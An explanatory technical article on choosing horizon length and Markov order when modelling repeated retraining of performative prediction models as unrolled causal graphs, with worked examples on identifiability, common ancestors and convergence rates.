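# Choosing horizon length and Markov order when unrolling repeated model retraining

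## How repeated retraining is drawn as a graph over time

Organisations that rely on predictive models periodically retrain them, replacing each model with one fitted to newer data. Banks do this with models of default risk, video platforms with models of watch time, and navigation services with models of travel time. The newer data are partly a product of the old model. Drivers who follow a traffic forecast crowd the recommended road, and an applicant with a high predicted risk of default gets a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when retraining is repeated.

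A graph of repeated model retraining contains one copy of every variable for each cycle of deployment and retraining. Drawing it requires choosing how many cycles to include (the horizon length) and how many past cycles each cycle directly depends on (the Markov order). Setting either number too low can lead to wrong answers, while setting either too high makes the graph hard to estimate and slow to compute with.

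### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which run from causes to their direct effects. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) uses a version called a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term from outside the model.

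An intervention overrides one of these equations. The notation do(T = 1) means setting T to 1 regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into T and keeps the arrows out of it. The result generally differs from what we observe in cases where T happened to be 1. For example, borrowers with high interest rates default more often partly because banks give high rates to risky borrowers. Comparing do(high rate) with do(low rate) isolates the effect of the rate itself.

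In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) treat deploying a model as a soft intervention. The new model replaces the equation that generated past decisions, and its output still varies with each person's features rather than being fixed at one value. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) draw a small graph in which this replacement matters. Features X point to the prediction Ŷ and to the outcome Y, and Ŷ also points to Y. Ordinary supervised learning leaves out the arrow from Ŷ to Y. With that arrow, the relation between X and Y in the data depends on which model made the predictions, so engineers who fit the relation and deploy the result change it.

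### Copying the loop round by round

Retraining is a cycle because the model affects behaviour, behaviour shapes the data, and the data determine the model. Causal graphs of this kind may not contain cycles, but dating each variable removes the cycle. Monday's forecast changes Monday's traffic, Monday's traffic enters the data for Tuesday's forecast, and nothing on Tuesday affects Monday. Blondel, Arias and Gavaldà (2016), in *Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks*, work with a similar case, two roads between the same two cities, where today's delay affects which road drivers take tomorrow. They represent the infinite daily graph with a small template and label every arrow that runs into the next day's copy "+1". The template may contain loops that include a labelled arrow, because those arrows point forward in time in the full graph, but the unlabelled arrows alone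 must not form a cycle.

For retraining, one copy covers a deployment round: one cycle in which an organisation deploys a model, people respond, and the organisation collects data and trains the next model. The copy of all the variables that belongs to one round is a time slice. The template looks like this:

| Node | Content | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model θ(t) | The parameters in use in round t | R(t − 1) |
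| Population state S(t) | Who is in the population, what they know and how they behave | S(t − 1), θ(t) |
| Features X(t) | The model's input about each person | S(t) |
| Outcomes Y(t) | The quantity to predict | S(t), X(t), and θ(t) through the prediction |
| Training data R(t) | Records from this round, plus any from earlier rounds | X(t), Y(t), sometimes θ(t) and R(t − 1) |
| Next model θ(t + 1) | The result of training, and the start of the next slice | R(t) |

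Real systems differ in which of these arrows are strong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of work on performative prediction, sorts feedback loops into types that match different rows of the table. In a sampling loop, decisions change how many people of each group remain in the data, an arrow from θ(t) to S(t). In an individual loop, they change a person's characteristics, which then appear in X(t). In an outcome loop, they act through the arrow into Y(t). The synthesis also lists loops in which decisions based on earlier predictions affect the training data directly. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

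Creager and colleagues redraw a sampling loop that Hashimoto and colleagues had modelled. Users tend to leave when a classifier serves them badly, so their group supplies less of the next round's data. Overall accuracy can rise as this happens, because the group with the worst predictions counts for less in the average. A graph of a single round would not show the group's decline.

The unrolled graph consists of copies of the template laid side by side and joined by the arrows that cross between slices. BNT (2001), the documentation of a software toolbox for Bayesian networks, demonstrates this with three slices. Because the structure and parameters repeat, the user specifies only the arrows within a slice, the arrows between neighbouring slices and the parameters of the first two slices. This repetition assumes that the probabilities of moving from one slice to the next are the same in every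 round, which Blondel and colleagues call time-invariance. The population may still change from round to round, as long as the laws governing that change stay the same.

The horizon, H, is the number of deployment rounds in the unrolled graph. The Markov order, k, is the number of past slices on which each slice directly depends. With k = 1, the future is independent of the past given the present. *Modelling Gene Expression Data using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* explains this for a simple chain, where X(t + 1) is independent of X(t − 1) given X(t). Kungurtsev, Idlahcen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Dynamic Bayesian Networks from Data*, give a more general form, in which a variable at t + 1 may depend on others in its own slice, on the slice at t, on its own values from t − 1 back to t − p, and on quantities that never change. The order is then p + 1. Truncation error is the difference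 between the answer from a graph cut to H slices or k lags and the answer from the uncut process.

### Distribution maps and transition maps

Some mathematical work on retraining includes the arrow from S(t − 1) to S(t), and some omits it. Perdomo and colleagues omit it. Their distribution map 𝒟 maps a deployed model to the data distribution it produces, and they interpret 𝒟(θ) as the distribution under a do-intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. The map is fixed, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever an organisation deploys it. The formalism describes the data after the distribution has settled. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that it does not specify how long people take to react.

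Retraining, which the technical papers also call repeated risk minimization, then follows the rule

θ(t + 1) = the θ that minimises the expected loss on data from 𝒟(θ(t)).

A stable point is a model that doesn't change when it is retrained on the data it induces. It need not be the model with the smallest loss on its own induced data. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where X is either 1 or −1 and θ is the coefficient in the prediction 1/2 + θX. Under squared loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the smallest loss is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and about 0.33. If repeated retraining converges, it converges to the stable point, however many steps the graph includes.

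*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) restores the arrow from S(t − 1) to S(t). Its transition map takes the previous data distribution and the deployed model and returns the next data distribution: d(t) = Tr(d(t − 1); θ(t)). The data can therefore keep shifting while the model stays the same, so an equilibrium consists of both a distribution that the model leaves unchanged and a model that minimises loss on that distribution. The Markov order is still one if each time slice contains the data distribution as well as the model. A graph that keeps only the models has a higher order, because the missing information must be recovered from older models.

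### A running example

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a case simple enough to compute by hand. A platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their actual watch time. The expected outcome is a part that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality, plus a multiple of the deployed prediction. Least-squares training returns the expected outcome, so for a single video the next model is

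θ(t + 1) = a + bθ(t).

Here a is the model-independent part and b is the feedback coefficient, which measures how far the outcome moves per unit change in the deployed prediction. The formula is exact when the data are plentiful enough to have no sampling error, the model class can represent the expected outcome, and a and b stay constant. With a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and a first model θ(0) = 0, four rounds of retraining give:

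- θ(1) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4
- θ(2) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64
- θ(3) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.784
- θ(4) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.784 = 0.8704

The stable point solves θ = 0.4 + 0.6θ, so it is 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1. The distance to it starts at 1 and falls to 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.1296. The contraction factor ρ is the factor by which this distance shrinks each round, or a bound on that factor. Here ρ equals b, and retraining converges because b lies between −1 and 1.

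The effect of an intervention fades at the same rate. Suppose the platform replaces θ(2) with the original model, which is do(θ(2) = 0). The next two models are then 0.4 and 0.64 instead of 0.784 and 0.8704, so the effect shrinks from 0.64 to 0.384 and then to 0.2304.

### Turning two lags into one

Now let half of the audience respond to the current model and the other half to its predecessor, a small case of the slow-moving groups that Brown and colleagues study. The feedback coefficient splits in two:

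θ(t + 1) = 0.4 + 0.3θ(t) + 0.3θ(t − 1).

If the model before θ(0) was also 0, the sequence is 0.4, 0.52, 0.676, 0.7588. It approaches the stable point more slowly than before, but that point is still 1. The Markov order is two because θ(t − 1) directly affects θ(t + 1).

State augmentation removes the long arrow. It adds variables that summarise the past to a slice, so that a higher-order process becomes first-order. Here one extra variable is enough, u(t) = θ(t − 1), and the process becomes

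θ(t + 1) = 0.4 + 0.3θ(t) + 0.3u(t), and u(t + 1) = θ(t).

Every arrow now spans a single round. With θ(2) = 0.52 and u(2) = 0.4, the first equation gives 0.4 + 0.156 + 0.12 = 0.676, as expected. Blondel and colleagues apply the same method to longer lags, grouping as many consecutive time samples into one slice as the longest lag requires. So the Markov order depends partly on what the modeller puts into a slice, and lowering it requires a bigger slice.

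A modeller who instead deletes the lag, dropping u(t) and assigning the whole 0.6 to θ(t), gets the original sequence back. That sequence overstates θ(2) by 0.12 and θ(4) by about 0.11, although its limit is correct.

### Where the memory comes from

People may react late to a deployed model, and the response lag is the number of rounds between the deployment and their reaction. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a new route recommendation, whereas borrowers may need years to work out how a lending model treats them. The lag in rounds depends on the retraining schedule. A reaction that takes two weeks is fourteen rounds late under daily retraining but falls within the same round under yearly retraining. Instead of a fixed lag, some formulations use an update share, m, which is the share of the population that adjusts to the current model in each round. Brown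 and colleagues write this as d(t) = (1 − m)d(t − 1) + m𝒟(θ(t)), which reduces to the plain distribution map when m = 1.

The training set can also be a source of memory. When developers keep old records, the graph gains an arrow from R(t − 1) to R(t), and the pool accumulates data from every model they have deployed. Hardt shows that the order can still stay at one for language models trained on a growing mix of real and model-generated text. If training fits the pool perfectly and all batches cover the same contexts in the same proportions, the current model already matches the whole pool, so the next model depends only on the current one and the new data. But each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so the transition from slice to slice changes over time.

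Unrecorded variables are harder to deal with. In a model by Creager and colleagues, a fixed attribute such as group membership affects the features and decisions of every round. Conditional on that attribute, the process is first-order. If the attribute isn't recorded, earlier rounds contain information about it that the latest round lacks, so the recorded data behave like a higher-order process. Kungurtsev and colleagues assume there are no such variables, and say that almost all algorithms that learn these graphs from data do the same.

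Unlogged predictions cause a related problem, because the model's effect on outcomes is then mixed with the effect of the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find that logging predictions is necessary to separate the two effects but not always sufficient. If the model is a deterministic function of the features, people with the same features always receive the same prediction, and the data may contain nothing that distinguishes the effects. Better records can lower the Markov order that a dataset seems to need, but they do not change how quickly borrowers adapt.

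### Notation

The papers use the same Greek letters for unrelated quantities. The letter β is the feedback coefficient in Hardt, a smoothness constant of the loss in Brown and colleagues, and the longest lag in Blondel and colleagues. The letter δ is a penalty that shrinks predictions in Hardt and the update share in Brown and colleagues. Each symbol below has only one meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in the papers |
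|---|---|---|
| H | Horizon | Various end dates |
| k | Markov order | β in Blondel and colleagues; p + 1 in Kungurtsev and colleagues |
| b | Feedback coefficient | β in Hardt; α in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues |
| ρ | Contraction factor | β/(1 + δ) in Hardt, for β ≥ 0 |
| m | Update share | δ in Brown and colleagues |

### The horizon depends on the question

One round is enough to predict only the next model. The lending model of Liu and colleagues, which Creager and colleagues translate into a causal graph, has one round, in which the bank decides whether to lend, the applicant repays or defaults, and the credit score changes once.

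To answer questions about the path of retraining, the graph must include every round up to some end date. In *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), a system retrains for T rounds, and each model has to perform well while it is in use. At the end, the system commits to one model, which is evaluated on the data it induces. A sequence of models can perform well at the end but badly in earlier rounds. In the running example, the model θ(1) = 0.4 leads to an average outcome of 0.64, an error of 0.24, while the error for θ(4) is only about 0.05.

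Cumulative harm is more sensitive to truncation. Hu and Zhang measure fairness at one chosen later step but add up the institution's loss over all steps until then. Suppose the harm in each round of the running example is the gap between the deployed model and the stable point. The first four deployed models contribute 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 2.176, compared with 2.5 for the endless process. The truncation error is 0.324, two and a half times the remaining gap of 0.1296 at θ(4). If the harm were θ(t) itself, the sum would grow by almost 1 in every later round, and no finite horizon would approximate the endless total. The modeller would then have to set an end date or give later rounds less weight.

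Finding the limit may not require unrolling, since one copy of the template gives the equation θ = a + bθ. That equation can have a solution even when retraining does not converge to it. With a = 0.4 and b = 1.2, the solution is −2, but retraining from 0 produces 0.4, 0.88 and 1.456, moving further from −2 each time.

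## What graph theory says about how many slices are needed

A modeller who knows which variables affect which, but none of the coefficients, can use the unrolled graph to find out which variables are independent and which effects of an intervention can be determined from the records without an experiment. A graph with too few slices can give wrong answers to both kinds of question, even when it contains every slice named in the question.

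### Effects that the records can reveal

An intervention on a variable X in round t may affect a variable Y in round t + α, as when today's traffic forecast affects delays a week from now. The effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables together determine it, whatever the equations behind the graph. The main obstacle is hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect two recorded ones. Each appears in the graph as a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects. For a finite graph, the standard ID algorithm either returns a formula for the effect or establishes that none exists. It cannot process an infinite graph, so the modeller has to choose a finite segment.

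The segment can end at slice t + α, because causes precede their effects and later slices have no bearing on Y. Where it must start depends on the hidden confounders. Blondel and colleagues, who call their repeating causal graphs dynamic causal networks, distinguish static confounders, which affect variables within one slice, from dynamic confounders, which affect variables in different slices. In their example of two roads, unrecorded weather that affects traffic on both roads on the same day is a static confounder. An unrecorded storm that disrupts traffic today and again tomorrow would be a dynamic one.

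### Hidden causes within one slice

If all confounders are static, a complete slice separates the past from the future, so once we know every variable in slice t, earlier slices don't help predict slice t + 1. An intervention in round t therefore disturbs the transitions into and out of slice t, and all later transitions follow their usual probabilities.

Blondel and colleagues need only four slices in this case, t − 2 to t + 1, however large α is. Running the ID algorithm on these slices gives a matrix A, which contains the probabilities of moving from slice t − 1 to slice t + 1 under the intervention. The ordinary transition matrix T, estimated from undisturbed records, covers all the other steps. Suppose that the intervention takes place in round 10, the outcome of interest is in round 20, and the distribution in round 0 is known. Then

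distribution in round 20 = T⁹ × A × T⁹ × distribution in round 0.

Nine ordinary steps lead to round 9, A leads from there to round 11, and nine more ordinary steps lead to round 20.

In one numerical example, traffic controllers fix the traffic on one road on a Thursday. With the matrices used here, each day's traffic depends on the previous day's only through that road, so Friday's traffic no longer depends on Wednesday's. The usual weekday and weekend matrices apply again from Friday on.

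The basic algorithm sometimes fails on an identifiable effect because it tries to identify the whole of slice t + 1. Blondel and colleagues fix this by considering only the variables in that slice that affect Y. The corrected algorithm finds every identifiable effect and uses the same four slices.

### Hidden causes that span slices

Dynamic confounders remove the separation between past and future. To see the consequence, suppose that unrecorded events on the video platform, such as holidays, raise watch time in two successive rounds. If we measure each model from the stable point, the retraining rule becomes

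θ(t + 1) = 0.6θ(t) + U(t) + U(t + 1),

where the events U are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. U(t) contributes to both θ(t) and θ(t + 1), so it confounds them. In undisturbed records the variance of θ(t) is 5, and a regression of each model on its predecessor gives a slope of 0.8. The deployed model's effect accounts for 0.6 of this, and the shared event for the remaining 1/5.

Now the platform sets θ(0) to a value x of its choosing. The regression slopes become:

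| Step | Slope without the intervention | Slope after do(θ(0) = x) |
|---|---|---|
| θ(0) to θ(1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| θ(1) to θ(2) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| θ(2) to θ(3) | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| θ(3) to θ(4) | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| θ(4) to θ(5) | 0.8 | 0.81 |

The first slope falls to 0.6 because x carries no information about U(0). The second rises because θ(1) now has a variance of only 2, half of it from U(1), so a high θ(1) is stronger evidence than before of an event that will also raise θ(2). The deployed model's effect stays at 0.6 throughout. A modeller who took the slope of 0.8 from the records and applied it three times would predict that 51% of the intervention's effect remains in θ(3), but the true figure is 22%.

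Blondel and colleagues show in general that, with dynamic confounders, a transition matrix that was constant before an intervention can change from round to round after it. Their algorithm starts from the same four slices but computes a new matrix for every later round, using a graph that runs from slice t − 1 up to that round. The graph grows with the horizon, and so does the amount of computation it requires.

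A longer graph doesn't always help. In the platform example, θ(0) affects θ(1) and also shares a hidden cause with it, so the effect is not identifiable from the graph and the records alone. We could fill in the table only because we assumed the equation. The corrected algorithm of Blondel and colleagues doesn't apply to the example either, because it requires the chain of confounders starting at X to end after finitely many slices. Here U(0) links θ(0) to θ(1), U(1) links θ(1) to θ(2), and the chain never ends.

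### Grouping rounds

Some hidden causes, called dynamic confounders, span several rounds. Blondel and colleagues call a dynamic confounder first-order if it spans at most twice the longest lag of any ordinary arrow, and higher-order if it spans more. They handle the higher-order kind by putting more rounds into each slice. For example, suppose the longest lag is two rounds and a confounder spans five. In slices of four rounds, a confounder linking rounds 4 and 9 skips the slice containing rounds 5 to 8. In slices of six rounds, every arrow and confounder ends in the slice where it starts or the next one.

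Grouping rounds into slices cannot make a dynamic confounder static. A hidden cause that links each round to the next crosses a slice boundary wherever the modeller draws the boundaries. The formal definition in Blondel and colleagues is misleading because it counts a confounder as static whenever it spans no more rounds than the longest arrow, but their four-slice result needs the stricter condition that no confounder crosses a slice boundary.

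Grouping also does not guarantee that the recorded variables form a first-order process. In the platform example, knowing θ(t − 1) helps to work out how much of θ(t) came from U(t). θ(t − 2) adds a little more information, and so does every earlier model. The models on their own therefore have no finite Markov order, although adding U(t) to each slice would make the process first-order.

### How far back the hidden causes reach

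For dynamic confounders, Blondel and colleagues argue that the slices from X to Y and one slice before them are enough. Their lemma shows that an effect identifiable in the endless graph is also identifiable in this shorter one. The modeller also needs the converse, because without it the shorter graph may yield a formula for an effect that is not identifiable in the endless graph.

Here is a case with five recorded variables per slice. X(t), D(t − 1) and F(t − 1) affect Y(t) directly, and E(t − 2) affects it through F(t − 1). Four hidden causes form a chain:

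X(t) ↔ D(t − 1) ↔ E(t − 2) ↔ F(t − 1) ↔ Y(t).

The same pattern repeats in every round. A graph of only slices t − 1 and t omits E(t − 2), which breaks the chain, so adjusting for D(t − 1) appears to be enough to isolate the effect of X(t) on Y(t). In the full graph, adjusting for D opens a path from X through E and F to Y. Blocking that path requires adjusting for F, which opens the last link to Y. The effect is therefore not identifiable, but a modeller can see this only if the graph includes slice t − 2.

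Jahn, Karnik and Schulman (2025), in *Causal Identification in Time Series Models*, give the first general limit on how far back such chains matter. Let w be the number of recorded variables per slice and q the largest number of rounds that any arrow or hidden confounder spans. The graph then needs at most

N = q × 2^(qw) × (qw + 1)^(2qw + 2)

slices before the intervention. Their proof relies on repetition. A chain can pass through a slice in only finitely many ways, so a very long chain must pass through two slices in the same way. Cutting out the stretch between them and joining the ends gives a shorter chain, which also exists in the graph because the arrows repeat. Repeating the cut brings the obstacle within N slices of the intervention.

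With q = 1, the limit is 2,916 slices for two variables and about 43 trillion for the six variables of the retraining template. Jahn and colleagues suspect that far fewer slices are needed, and their limit covers every possible pattern of arrows, including very unusual ones. If an organisation has retrained a model 40 times and nothing from before the first deployment matters, a graph of all 40 rounds is certain to reach far enough back, because there are no earlier rounds.

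The same number N limits how far ahead a modeller must check, because an effect that is identifiable at every distance from 0 to N − 1 rounds is identifiable at all distances. Checking only a few short distances is not enough. Jahn and colleagues construct graphs with 31 variables per slice in which all effects of an intervention are identifiable up to nine rounds ahead, but one effect 29 rounds ahead is not.

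These results require q to be finite. A permanent unrecorded attribute, such as group membership, confounds every pair of rounds, so it has no finite span and the limit does not apply.

### Independence within a finite window

Questions about independence also depend on slices outside the period of interest. In *Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory*, Gerhardus, Wahl and colleagues (2023) show how to replace the endless graph with a finite marginal graph, which covers a chosen window of rounds and preserves all the independences among the recorded variables in that window. It keeps the arrows between these variables and adds double-headed arrows for common causes outside the window. It also adds arrows for effects that unrecorded variables pass on. The method can handle permanent attributes because it allows a hidden variable to depend on its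 own previous value.

The marginal graph can thus have few slices, but finding its double-headed arrows may require searching many earlier slices for common ancestors. A variable's ancestors are the variable itself and any variable from which a sequence of arrows leads to it.

Suppose that a hidden driver L affects X and Y within the same round. X also depends on its own value seven rounds back, and Y on its own value five rounds back. L has no memory, and there are no other arrows. X(t) and Y(t − 1) then have a common ancestor 21 rounds back:

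X(t) ← X(t − 7) ← X(t − 14) ← X(t − 21) ← L(t − 21)

L(t − 21) → Y(t − 21) → Y(t − 16) → Y(t − 11) → Y(t − 6) → Y(t − 1)

No later round works, because the copies of L affecting X(t) lie 0, 7, 14, 21, … rounds back, while those affecting Y(t − 1) lie 1, 6, 11, 16, 21, … rounds back. The smallest number in both lists is 21.

A graph cut to the last 20 rounds would therefore imply that X(t) and Y(t − 1) are independent, although they are generally correlated. A modeller who relied on that graph could mistake the correlation for a direct effect of Y(t − 1) on X(t) and add a false feedback arrow. The marginal graph for rounds t − 1 and t instead has a double-headed arrow between Y(t − 1) and X(t).

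This is hard to predict from the Markov order. No lag exceeds seven, so slices of seven rounds would make the process first-order, yet the common ancestor is three such slices back. The horizon has to cover the whole path from that ancestor, and the order limits only the length of each arrow along it.

If the self-lags are instead 4 and 6, the copies of L that affect X(t) all lie an even number of rounds before t, and those that affect Y(t − 1) all lie an odd number of rounds before t. X(t) and Y(t − 1) therefore never share an ancestor, however many slices the graph contains.

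### Two shortcuts that fail

A graph collapsed over time has one node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another at any lag. It is finite and easy to search, but it omits the lags, so searching it cannot always determine whether two variables at given times are dependent. For example, the system with self-lags 7 and 5 and the system with self-lags 4 and 6 have the same collapsed graph, in which L affects X and Y and each of these affects itself. Yet X(t) and Y(t − 1) are dependent in one system and independent in the other.

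Gerhardus and colleagues prove that the shortcut works if every variable depends on its own value in the previous round. The influence of a common ancestor in the collapsed graph can then carry forward one round at a time until it reaches both variables in the rounds being compared. Not every variable in the retraining template meets this condition, but the population state does, through the arrow from S(t − 1) to S(t), and it affects every other variable. Any two variables therefore share an ancestor, however many rounds separate them.

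Another shortcut is to search a window whose length follows a simple rule. Gerhardus and colleagues consider two such rules and give a counterexample to each:

- Adding up all the lags, plus the length of the window of interest, gives 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 rounds in the example above, where the common ancestor is 21 rounds back. In their own counterexample, the rule gives 10 rounds and the ancestor is 12 rounds back.
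- Multiplying the non-zero lags, and again adding the length of the window, gives 35 + 1 = 36 rounds in the example above, which is enough. It fails for a system of five variables in which every lag is 1. The product is then 1 however many arrows there are, so the rule gives two rounds, but two of the variables have their first common ancestor three rounds back.

### From common ancestors to a cut-off

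The general solution treats the matching of dates as an equation in whole numbers, known as a linear Diophantine equation. Each route from a possible common ancestor to a variable has a basic lag, to which a path can add any number of trips around the loops along the way. In the example, the routes from L to Y(t − 1) and X(t) start in the same round if

1 + 5n = 7n′

for some non-negative whole numbers n and n′. The solution n = 4, n′ = 3 gives the ancestor at 21 rounds.

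Often it is enough to know whether a solution exists. If both routes contain loops, a solution exists exactly when the greatest common divisor of all the loop lengths divides the difference between the basic lags. For loop lengths 7 and 5, the divisor is 1, so X and Y share an ancestor at every distance. For 4 and 6, it is 2, so they share one only when an even number of rounds separates them. If only one route has loops, a finite search determines whether a solution exists, and if neither has, the basic lags must be equal. Gerhardus and colleagues prove that a finite number of such equations covers all the routes in a graph, even if there are infinitely many paths.

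From these equations they also derive a cut-off, a number of past rounds that is always enough to search. Let p be the length of the window of interest, with p = 1 for rounds t − 1 and t. Let g be the largest total lag around any loop that visits no variable twice, s the sum of the total lags of all such loops, and r the largest total lag along any path without loops. Where several arrows with different lags connect the same variables, each total uses the longest. The cut-off is

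(g² + 1)(p + r + s) + g[(g − 1)² + 1].

In the example, g = 7, s = 12, r = 0 and p = 1, so the cut-off is 50 × 13 + 7 × 37 = 909 rounds. The retraining template with all its optional arrows has seven loops, each with a lag of one round, which gives g = 1, s = 7 and r = 1. The cut-off for the same window is 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 rounds.

Both numbers are sufficient but larger than necessary. Gerhardus and colleagues call the formula rough and expect solving the equations directly to be faster. The formula is useful mainly as a guarantee that if no common ancestor appears within the cut-off, none exists. It does not account for how strong a dependence is. The dependence between X(t) and Y(t − 1) passes through seven self-links and may be too weak to matter, depending on how much it decays along the way.

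Deriving independences from an endless graph also requires the process to have a well-defined distribution that obeys the graph. This is known to hold for stationary linear processes with normally distributed noise, and many other studies assume it. The running example meets this condition when b = 0.6 and the noise is normally distributed. With b = 1.2 the process is not stationary, but a modeller can avoid the problem by starting the graph at an actual first round.

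### When the arrows stop repeating

The arguments for these limits assume that every round contains the same variables, with the same causes at the same lags and the same pattern of hidden confounders. The strength of the effects may change between rounds. Blondel and colleagues allow a different transition matrix for each step, and Jahn and colleagues allow a different equation in each round. A growing training pool therefore satisfies the assumption, even though each new batch has less weight than the last.

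A redesigned pipeline may not keep the same arrows and lags. Developers might add a feature or discard old records, which removes the arrow from R(t − 1) to R(t). They might also retrain more often, which lengthens the response lag, measured in rounds.

Even a small change to one lag can move the nearest common ancestor by many rounds. Suppose a redesign ten rounds ago shortened the self-lag of X from seven rounds to six. X(t) now depends on X(t − 6). L(t − 6) affects both X(t − 6) and Y(t − 6), and Y(t − 6) affects Y(t − 1). The nearest common ancestor of X(t) and Y(t − 1) is therefore six rounds back. A modeller who still used the old arrows would look for it 21 rounds back.

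Gerhardus and colleagues point out that their method needs repetition only from the distant past up to some finite round. After a single redesign, a modeller can draw each later slice individually with the new arrows and apply the method to all the earlier ones. If developers change the pipeline every few rounds, there may be no long repeating stretch to summarise, and the modeller has to draw each version's slices with their own arrows.

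## What convergence proofs say about the number of rounds

The limits from graph theory are the same for strong and weak effects, so they do not show when an early round has stopped mattering in practice. Convergence proofs bound how fast retraining approaches a stable point, and a modeller can use that bound to calculate a horizon. The results below assume that people respond to each model within its own round and that developers train only on the latest data. Under these assumptions the Markov order is one, so only the horizon remains to be chosen. The results change if people react late or developers pool data from several rounds.

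### The contraction theorem

Perdomo and colleagues derive the speed of convergence from three constants:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model moves. If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
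- Smoothness, β, limits how strongly the data affect the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. Moving a data point by d changes the gradient by at most βd.
- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. At a distance d from the minimum, the gradient is at least γd.

Their definition of smoothness also limits how fast the gradient changes with the model, but the proof does not use that part.

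Take two deployed models, θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that developers train on the resulting data. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The two data distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. G(θ′) minimises the loss on the data from θ′, so the gradient there is zero. On the data from θ, the gradient at the same point is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. G(θ) minimises the loss on the data from θ. By strong convexity, the gradient at G(θ′) on those data is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
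4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

The contraction factor is therefore ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and there is exactly one stable point. Taking θ′ to be that point and repeating the argument for t rounds gives

distance after t rounds ≤ ρ^t × D,

where D is the starting distance.

In the running example, changing the prediction by 1 moves the outcome by 0.6, so ε = 0.6. The squared loss (y − θ)² has gradient 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2. This gives ρ = 0.6, which is exactly the factor by which the distance shrinks each round. In other systems ρ is only an upper bound on this factor, and retraining may converge faster.

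### From the contraction factor to a horizon

A graph of H rounds ends with the model θ(H). To bring that model within a tolerance η of the stable point, it is enough that ρ^H × D ≤ η, or

H ≥ log(D/η) / log(1/ρ).

Perdomo and colleagues state a simpler condition, H ≥ log(D/η)/(1 − ρ), which requires slightly more rounds. For a tolerance of 1% of the starting distance, it gives 12 rounds instead of 10 at ρ = 0.6, and 461 instead of 459 at ρ = 0.99.

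The formula applies to the final model. For cumulative harm, again measured as the distance to the stable point in each round, the omitted part of the sum is at most

ρ^H × D / (1 − ρ).

A modeller may also discount later rounds, multiplying the harm in round t by c^t for some c below 1. The omitted part is then at most (cρ)^H × D / (1 − cρ). The table gives the number of rounds needed to keep each error within 1% of D, with c = 0.95 for the discounted sum.

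| ρ | Final model | Sum over rounds | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 | 122 |

The tolerance for a sum needs to be defined relative to either D or the total. At ρ = 0.99 the infinite sum can reach 100D, so a tolerance of 1% of D is far stricter than 1% of the total. If 1% of the total is enough, 459 rounds also suffice for the sum.

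Discounting also gives a finite horizon when the harm is about the same in every round. With c = 0.95, the first 90 rounds contain 99% of the discounted total, whatever the value of ρ.

The starting distance D is usually unknown, but the first update bounds it. Each update covers at least a share 1 − ρ of the remaining distance, so D is at most the size of the first update divided by 1 − ρ. In the running example this gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, the correct value. The same reasoning applies when developers stop retraining once the updates fall below a threshold, a rule that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe. At ρ = 0.99, an update of 0.001 may still leave the model 0.099 away from the stable point.

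### Errors in the contraction factor

Small errors in ρ hardly change the horizon when ρ is moderate. For a tolerance of 1%, a value between 0.595 and 0.605 gives 9 or 10 rounds. An error of the same size matters much more near 1, where 0.985 gives 305 rounds and 0.995 gives 919. The horizon there is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), so its accuracy depends on the relative error in 1 − ρ. A modeller who assumes 0.99 and draws 459 rounds expects 1% of the starting distance to remain, but 10% remains if the true factor is 0.995.

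The factor also depends on how fully developers retrain. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a version in which each round takes a single gradient step instead of fitting the new data fully. If each round in the running example moves the model a quarter of the way to the least-squares solution, it multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9. The 1% horizon then rises from 10 rounds to 44, although people respond exactly as before.

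With finite data, extra rounds eventually stop helping. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on large enough samples reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there, provided ρ is below 1/2. Within that neighbourhood, sampling error can push the model away from the stable point again. If each model in the running example has a random error with standard deviation 0.04, the models eventually scatter around the stable point with standard deviation 0.05. The systematic distance falls below that level after six rounds, so a tolerance of 1% would be smaller than the noise.

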